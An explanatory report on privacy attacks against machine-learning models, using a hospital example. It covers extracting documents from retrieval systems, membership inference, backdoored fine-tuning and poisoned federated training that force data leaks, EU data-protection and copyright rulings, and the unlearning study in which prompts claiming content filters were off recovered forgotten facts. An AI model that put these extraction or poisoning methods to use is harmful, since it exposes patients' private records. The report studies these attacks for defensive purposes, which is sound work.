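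Side channels can expose users' queries as well as training data. Some proposed security filters store every image users submit and reject new images that closely resemble a stored one, because attackers often send many slight variations of one image. To catch attackers who use several accounts, these filters compare images across all users. Debenedetti and colleagues submitted 1,000 images that earlier users had sent and 1,000 that nobody had sent, and they could correctly tell from the rejections which group every image belonged to. If a diagnostic service used such a filter, someone who had Elena's X-ray could find out whether a doctor had already submitted it. Comparing images only within each account would close this leak, but attackers could then avoid detection by opening more accounts.

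### How a system retrieves documents

Many companies connect a language model to a retrieval database so that it can answer questions about documents it was not trained on. The usual name for this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In a hospital, it would typically work like this:

1. Software splits the doctors' notes into passages. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
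2. When a doctor asks a question, the software turns the question into an embedding too.
3. It compares the question with the passages and selects the few most similar ones.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer based on them.

The usual measure of similarity between a question q and a passage d is

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 and one at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.60, so the formula ranks the first passage higher regardless of who is asking.

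*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details from an individual patient's file. A reader can't tell whether the details came from the model's parameters or from the prompt, but the hospital needs to know because the remedies differ. Deleting the file from the database stops a retrieval leak, though copies may remain in logs. Memorised text stays in the parameters until the developer changes the model. Training with differential privacy limits memorisation, but it doesn't protect a document that the software puts in the prompt.

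### Extracting retrieved documents

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built retrieval systems from open-weight models and 1,165 Wikipedia articles. They chose articles created after 1 November 2023, which the models were unlikely to have trained on. When instructed to repeat the retrieved text, most of the models largely did so. Larger models tended to copy it more accurately, perhaps because they followed instructions better.

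The researchers also tested 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that creators can add instructions and files to. They extracted text from the files of all 25, using at most two queries for each. With 100 queries to GPTs they had set up themselves, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a Wikipedia collection of about 1.6 million words. These amount to roughly 32,000 and 47,000 words, so the percentage was lower for the collection because it was larger, not because it was better protected. If OpenAI had trained the model on the book, some of the recovered text may have been memorised in training rather than taken from the file.

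These tests date from March 2024, and later systems may resist such simple instructions better. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) write in *ALDEN* that existing extraction attacks typically recover little data and have limited practical effect, although they were introducing their own stronger attack.

Developers can defend against leaks by telling the model not to repeat documents, having it summarise them, rejecting suspicious questions or excluding passages only loosely related to the question. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary can still contain the sensitive fact, and that a strict similarity threshold also removes passages that would have helped an honest user.

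### Finding out whether a document is in the database

Membership inference also works on retrieval databases, where a member is a document in the database, whether or not the developer trained the model on it. If the database holds a document, the system should retrieve it and answer questions about it in detail. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a system five ordinary-looking questions about each candidate document. They counted the answers containing a statement the document supported and subtracted the number of refusals.

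The tests covered three collections of scientific and medical papers and four language models, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each collection. The AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found between 30.6% and 90.6% of members. At the 90.6% detection rate, a positive verdict would be right about 91% of the time if one candidate in ten were in the database, and about 8% of the time if one in a thousand were.

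These results are much stronger than those for pre-trained language models, where even LiRA did not reach an AUC of 0.7 in realistic tests. Each page of training data changes a model only slightly, whereas a retrieval system adds the relevant passage to the model's prompt.

*Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that used 30 yes-or-no questions and cost less than two cents per document. Nguyen and colleagues report that with only five questions, this attack usually found no members at a false-positive rate of 1%. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since each answer provides little information and the attack was designed for more questions. Naseh and colleagues also noticed that a language model could often answer questions about a document without retrieving it, which makes members harder to recognise.

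The attacker must already have the document, as with the X-rays in the medical audit. A positive result could still confirm that a clinic treated the patient named in a leaked letter, or that a company is using a rival's confidential report.

The questions are hard to detect because they look like normal use. GPT-4, used as a detector, flagged only about 6% of them. A similarity-based detector caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88% of harmless questions. Rewording the questions, reordering the retrieved passages and adding noise to the answers did not stop the attack. With one of the models, the attack's AUC stayed around 0.90 under all these defences.

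### Checking permission at the database

All these defences try to control what the user learns from a document after the software has retrieved it. It is safer to check permission at the database before the search begins. If a billing clerk has no right to read Elena's notes, the software should search as though they did not exist. The model then can't reveal them, however the clerk words the question. The clerk also can't infer that they are in the database, because the answer would be the same without them.

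Checking the answer after the model has written it is weaker, because the software would have to recognise Elena's details even when the model paraphrases them. A refusal could also confirm that the hospital has a file on her, much as a blocked output confirms that a text was in the training data.

The permission check has to use the identity of the logged-in user, not a name typed into the chat. It also fails if the chatbot connects to the database through a single account that can read everything, because the database then can't distinguish a doctor's request from a clerk's. When someone changes departments, the hospital must update their permissions in the retrieval database as well as in the original records system. Even a correct check doesn't stop an authorised doctor from copying notes, or protect the prompt once it reaches an outside company.

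Permission checks also limit the damage from a tampered model. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) describes how someone who adds poisoned examples to a model's fine-tuning data can later make the model reveal retrieved documents. If the database checked permissions, the attacker would get only documents they were already allowed to read.

### Poisoning shared training

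Poisoned contributions can also make a model memorise other people's records. Hospitals might train a shared model because none has enough patients alone, or because the law restricts moving patient data. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the updated parameters to a central server. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends the result back for another round. The shared model can still memorise the records, even though they never leave the hospitals.

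In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (June 2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues showed that one participant can greatly increase this memorisation without seeing the other participants' records. The attacker has to know what the target record looks like, for example a form with a named patient and a field for a Social Security number, but not the number itself. The poisoned contributions train the model to assign low probabilities to wrong values for that field. Ordinary training on the real record then makes the correct value much more probable than the others.

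The researchers tested 100 invented secrets in each of nine language models, which ranged from 82 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted the secrets to which a model gave a probability above 50%, so that a single attempt would reveal each one more often than not.

| What the attacker controls | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| The training procedure and some of the data | 0–1% | 99–100% |
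| Some of the data only | 0–1% | 54–100% |
| One of ten participants in federated training | 0–7% | 83–100% |

An attacker would rarely control the training procedure without being able to see the records. Contributing data is more realistic, although the researchers assumed that this attacker also had a model of the same design as the target. The three Llama models were the most exposed to poisoned data, at 98–100%, even though they were fine-tuned with LoRA and showed no leaks without poisoning. A LoRA model that leaks little in ordinary tests can therefore still be vulnerable to a malicious contributor.

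The poisoned models did about as well as the others on standard tests of general ability, so a developer who relied on those tests would not notice the attack. But the experiments favoured memorisation, because the researchers trained the models for many passes and the secrets were short numbers in a standard format. The results don't show that an attacker could recover a whole discharge letter this way.

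### Defences for shared training

When Al Mamun and colleagues trained a model with differential privacy, it no longer output the secret. They then tried to identify the secret by comparing the model's loss on many candidate numbers, and concluded that their method bypasses differential privacy. Their results don't support so broad a claim. At ε = 10, the correct number ranked between 51st and 100th. It ranked first only when the noise was so weak that ε was infinite, so there was no guarantee to bypass. They also report this test for only one secret in one small model.

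In principle, poisoning can't break the guarantee, which holds whatever the other records contain. The duplicate attack succeeded only because the clean-up came before the private training, so the target's presence changed how many planted records remained.

In practice, the noise makes the model less accurate. At ε = 10, the model's loss on new text was 4.8 (a perplexity of about 120), compared with about 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2) when the noise was negligible, so the private model was of little use. Larger datasets and better tuning might reduce the gap, but this experiment didn't test either.

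The researchers also tested four defences that a federated server can apply to the participants' updates:

| Defence | Stopped the attack | Rejected honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| M-Krum | No | Yes |
| FreqFed | No | No |
| Mesas | Yes | Yes |
| AlignIns | Yes | No |

AlignIns, which checks for updates that point in an unusual direction, gave the best result. The test used one small model and one malicious participant in ten, and the researchers did not report testing it against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

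Such defences can also create side channels. FoolsGold, another defence against poisoning, reduces the influence of participants whose updates are very similar, because they may be working together. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on a face-recognition model with a malicious participant who had other photographs of a target participant's main subject. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold reduced the influence of both, and the model stopped improving on the attacker's photographs. This let the attacker correctly tell 85% of the time whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack without the side channel. Hospitals that train a model together should therefore vet participants rather than rely only on the server to detect malicious ones.

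## Whether a trained model contains personal data under European law

Hospitals that train a model together keep their records on site but exchange parameters. If those parameters count as personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the model itself. The hospitals then need a legal basis for keeping and sharing it, and patients may be able to demand that their data be removed from it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR still covers the training records and any personal data that users enter, but not the parameters.

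### Personal and anonymous data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information need not include a name. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), gives the example of a library card that shows only a number. The number is personal data for anyone who can look it up in the library's database. Information is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", which depends on cost, time and the available technology.

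It is not obvious how the definition of personal data applies to a model, because a model has no row for Elena Marsh that someone could look up. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The Board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It reasoned that training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a mathematical form that nobody can read directly.

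Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident

Some models cannot count as anonymous because of what they are designed to do, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Regulators have to decide the rest case by case. The EDPB expects them to check whether the developer tested the model against membership and attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction of records, and the theft or regurgitation of training data. The EDPB's footnotes cite several of the attacks described earlier, including those on Google's prediction service and ChatGPT. Passing such a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried. Regulators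 should also look at how the developer chose and filtered the data, and whether it used regularisation or differential privacy.

The opinion sets no number for "insignificant". It guides regulators, and courts may take a different view.

### An invented hospital model

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight language model on 10,000 discharge letters, one per patient, and lets its doctors query it. The hospital's testers give the model the opening of each letter and count how many patients' phone numbers it completes correctly. They use a comparison model to rule out guesses.

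| Version tested | Phone numbers recovered | Result under the EDPB's test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12 | Not anonymous |
| Original model behind a filter that blocks phone numbers | 0 through the chat, 12 from the parameters | Not anonymous |
| Model retrained on letters without identifiers, with differential privacy at ε = 1 | 0 | Possibly anonymous |

Twelve in 10,000 is 0.12%, but the test applies to each person, so the low average doesn't change the result for those 12 patients. The filter reduces what users can obtain by querying the model, but someone with the parameter file could run the model without the filter.

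The third version still has to pass a membership test. Differential privacy limits how far any result can change an attacker's odds that Elena's letter was in the training data:

odds afterwards ≤ e^ε × odds beforehand

If a colleague starts with a 10% suspicion, the odds are 1 to 9. At ε = 1 they can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, or a probability of about 23%. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 11%. The hospital would have to persuade a regulator that an increase from 10% to 23% is insignificant, which would be harder if all the letters came from an HIV clinic.

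The answer can also change if more people gain access to the same model. The EDPB accepts that a model available only to employees may need less testing than a public one, since fewer people can attack it. If the hospital later publishes the parameters, it will have to assess the model again.

Elena would struggle to show that the model contains her data, because membership tests rarely prove anything about a single record. The GDPR puts much of this burden on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a regulator can't confirm the hospital's claim of anonymity from its documents, the regulator can find that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

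### The Hamburg authority's argument

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the HmbBfDI concluded that large language models store no personal data. It argued that models break text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" might become "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In its view, none of these fragments contains information about a person, and the parameters record only how fragments tend to follow one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and internet addresses as personal data, but those identify a particular car or device, and through it a person. The Hamburg authority sees no such link in tokens or parameters.

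It also disputed what extraction attacks show. A model can produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and checking whether the statement came from the training data requires access to those data, which developers seldom publish. The $200 that researchers spent on querying ChatGPT did not cover their expertise, their time or the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison. Under the Court's case law, identification is not reasonably likely if it takes disproportionate effort or is illegal, and bypassing a model's safeguards may be a crime in Germany.

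In the Hamburg authority's view, storing a language model is not in itself processing personal data, and people can't demand access to the model or deletion from it. Their rights cover the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority still requires developers to have a legal basis for training on personal data, and tells organisations that run models to guard against data extraction.

The argument about tokens is weak, because a text file is also made of fragments that mean nothing alone, and their order carries the information. If a model reliably produces a patient's phone number after her name, and would not have done so without her record, the parameters preserve that order in some form. The Hamburg authority replies that no key can restore the whole training set, which is true, but a model can still retain a single document even if almost all of its training data is lost.

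The point about coincidence is much stronger, because many of the e-mail addresses that models completed were easy to guess. The argument about effort depends on the case. An attacker can check a phone number by calling it, without any training data, and some chatbots in 2025 reproduced long stretches of a novel when simply asked to continue. The EDPB also counts data that a model outputs by accident, without anyone trying to extract them.

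Theft remains a difficult case because the EDPB wants controllers to consider outsiders who gain access to a model that was not meant to be available to them, while the Court's case law disregards illegal means of identification. A hospital could argue that a stolen parameter file falls outside the definition of personal data, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument when deciding how well to guard the file.

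Others took positions closer to the EDPB's. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the German state's data protection authority said in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, so providers must assess what third parties could get as output. The law firm VISCHER (2024) argued that identification depends on the prompt, and that whether anyone is likely to use a prompt that identifies someone depends on the application. On this view, the same parameters could be personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices. This fits the wording about reasonably likely means, but a developer that publishes a model can't foresee every application.

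### A model can contain personal data lawfully

Even if one memorised phone number makes a model personal data, as may be the case for almost every large language model, the model can still be lawful. A hospital's patient database is full of personal data, and it is lawful if the hospital has a legal basis for it and protects it. The same conditions can make a model lawful.

Many developers rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. The EDPB asks whether the interest is lawful, clear and real, whether the developer needs these personal data to pursue it, and whether the rights of the people concerned outweigh it. Memorisation matters most for the last question. A developer that removed duplicates, filtered out contact details and tested for leaks has a better case than one that did none of this, even if a few records remain. The GDPR is stricter about medical data and forbids using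 them unless a specific exception applies.

Even if the training was unlawful, the whole model need not be. Regulators have discretion over the remedy, which must be proportionate. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| What happens after unlawful training | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The developer uses a model that still contains personal data | Depends on the case |
| Another organisation uses such a model | It should have checked how the developer trained the model |
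| Someone makes the model truly anonymous first | The earlier breach should not affect the model's operation |

The Hamburg authority would hold only the developer responsible for unlawful training, not an organisation that buys the model. The EDPB's position seems preferable because it gives buyers a reason to ask where the training data came from, though few hospitals could verify the answer.

A practical objection to treating memorised records as a minor defect in an otherwise clean model is that the same parameters support both a memorised phone number and everything else. An administrator can delete or lock one row of a database, but a hospital can't copy or share the lawful part of a model without the rest.

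### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Two courts considered a similar question about copyright in November 2025, a week apart, and reached different results.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's claim that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in answer to simple requests. The court largely agreed, finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and that memorising them was itself a form of copying, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on equipment in Germany. OpenAI has appealed.

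In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge ruled that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

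The decisions conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court saw outputs that matched the lyrics, while the London judge had to decide whether a model that did not store the pictures could still be a copy of them. The courts also applied different laws to different kinds of model.

The Munich court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno over six songs. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that this judgment isn't final either. In the OpenAI judgment, the Munich court mentioned a Hungarian case about Google's Gemini chatbot, in which the EU's Court of Justice may settle some of these questions. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright. The Court often follows its advisers but doesn't have to.

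### Why copyright does not settle the privacy question

The Munich ruling weakens the Hamburg argument, because the court held that the model contained the lyrics even though models process lyrics as tokens too. But the nine songs, like the extracted novels, were well known, so the ruling is weak evidence about whether a model contains a letter that appeared once in its training data.

Copyright also protects an author's expression, while the GDPR protects information about people. The sentence "Elena Marsh is HIV-positive" is too short and factual for copyright to protect, and a model that paraphrases her letter may copy none of its wording, but both outputs would reveal her diagnosis. A membership attack can reveal it without producing any text, so a model could pass the London test and fail the EDPB's. The reverse is also possible, since a model can reproduce a song that contains no information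 about an identifiable person apart from its author.

The remedies differ as well. OpenAI could pay GEMA for a licence and keep the lyrics in its models. A hospital can't buy a similar licence for patient data, because patients have no equivalent of GEMA to grant one. It needs a legal basis for each person's data, and in many cases has to consider requests for deletion.

### Deleting one person from a model

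The GDPR's right to erasure lets people ask a controller to delete their personal data, for example because the controller no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, such as when a hospital has a legal duty to keep a patient's medical record, but that duty doesn't obviously extend to a model trained on the record.

Under the Hamburg view, the hospital would have to deal only with the model's inputs and outputs, perhaps by blocking answers about her. If the EDPB is right and the model still contains her data, blocking those answers would not remove the data from the model.

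The reliable remedy is to delete her record and train the model again. This may take hours for a small diagnostic model, but for a large language model it costs far too much to repeat for every request. An organisation that downloaded the model can't retrain it because it doesn't have the training data. Machine unlearning adjusts the existing parameters instead, aiming for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on her record but keeps everything else it learned.

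The simplest method runs training in reverse, raising the loss on the text to be forgotten, but this can badly damage the rest of the model. Newer methods limit the change by comparing the model with its original version, train it to give plausible alternative answers, or disrupt the internal signals that the text produces. If a method goes so far that the model predicts Elena's letter worse than letters that weren't in its training data, an attacker can infer that someone deliberately removed her letter.

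### Recovering supposedly forgotten facts

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether such methods withstand a persistent questioner. It used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom a model can know about only from being trained on this set.

The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3.2 on all 200 authors, then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. A second language model wrote prompts for the 40 questions about those two authors and rewrote the prompts that failed. It used eight approaches, such as presenting the prompt as academic research or telling the Llama model that its content filters were off. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted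 as a recovery.

| Unlearning method | Forget quality (1 is best) | Answers counted as recovered |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | Not applicable | 87.5% |

Forget quality measures how closely the model's behaviour on ordinary versions of the questions resembles that of a model never trained on the two authors. SimNPO scored almost perfectly on this measure, yet the attack succeeded nearly as often against it as against the model that had forgotten nothing. Microsoft Research's announcement of the study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

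The often-quoted 84.3% is the result for the method with the lowest forget quality. All four percentages may also be too high. One fact the paper lists as recovered is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. In another example, the model described a florist and a game developer as an architect and a journalist, and the scoring model counted this as a leak. A human reviewer agreed with the scoring model on only seven of ten answers, though one of its three errors was a real leak that it missed. The researchers gave no recovery rate for a model that had never trained on the two authors. That rate would have shown how many answers came from guessing or lenient scoring.

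Still, some of the leaks are hard to dispute. One supposedly cleaned model repeated word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style. The study therefore shows that good scores on ordinary questions don't prove deletion, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would recover a real patient's details. It covers one small model and two invented people, and a hospital's letters would be messier.

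When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages without any tricks, only about 3% of the answers counted as leaks. They measured leaks by overlap with the reference answers, which may miss correct answers worded differently. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that forgetting varied substantially with the language and script of the question in several model families. A hospital that checks an erasure only in English could therefore miss a leak.

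Users can also infer a deleted fact from related facts that remain in the model. If a developer removes Elena's HIV diagnosis but leaves the names of the drugs she takes, a user can work out the diagnosis. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes finding the related facts that reveal the deleted one and removing enough of them to prevent the inference. This made removal more thorough in the paper's tests, but it requires deleting more information, and the developer must first find every way to infer the fact.

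Attackers who have the parameters can also retrain the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have unlearned, then tested them on other unlearned facts that could not be guessed from the first set. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on information from pre-training, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. Some recovery tests are less convincing because, as Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, a test can add substantial new information to a model, which researchers can then mistake for information the model had retained.

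For now, developers should retrain the model if they can afford to, and otherwise should not describe unlearning as erasure. It is more honest to offer to block answers about the person and leave their data out of the next version. However, the old version keeps the data until the developer retires it, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model.

### The proposed GDPR amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would affect several of these disputes. One would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI systems, unless the interests or rights of the people whose data is used outweigh them. Another would state that information is not personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by reasonably likely means, even if someone else could. This might help a hospital that runs another company's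 model, but whether a parameter file counts as personal data would then depend on who holds it. The changes will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

The proposal also covers health data and other sensitive information that end up in a model despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it finds or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model from using them in its answers or disclosing them to others. The rule allows for cases where deletion from a trained model may be impractical, but patients would then depend on output filters, which have the weaknesses described earlier. It would also be of little help to a hospital that deliberately trained its model on diagnoses.
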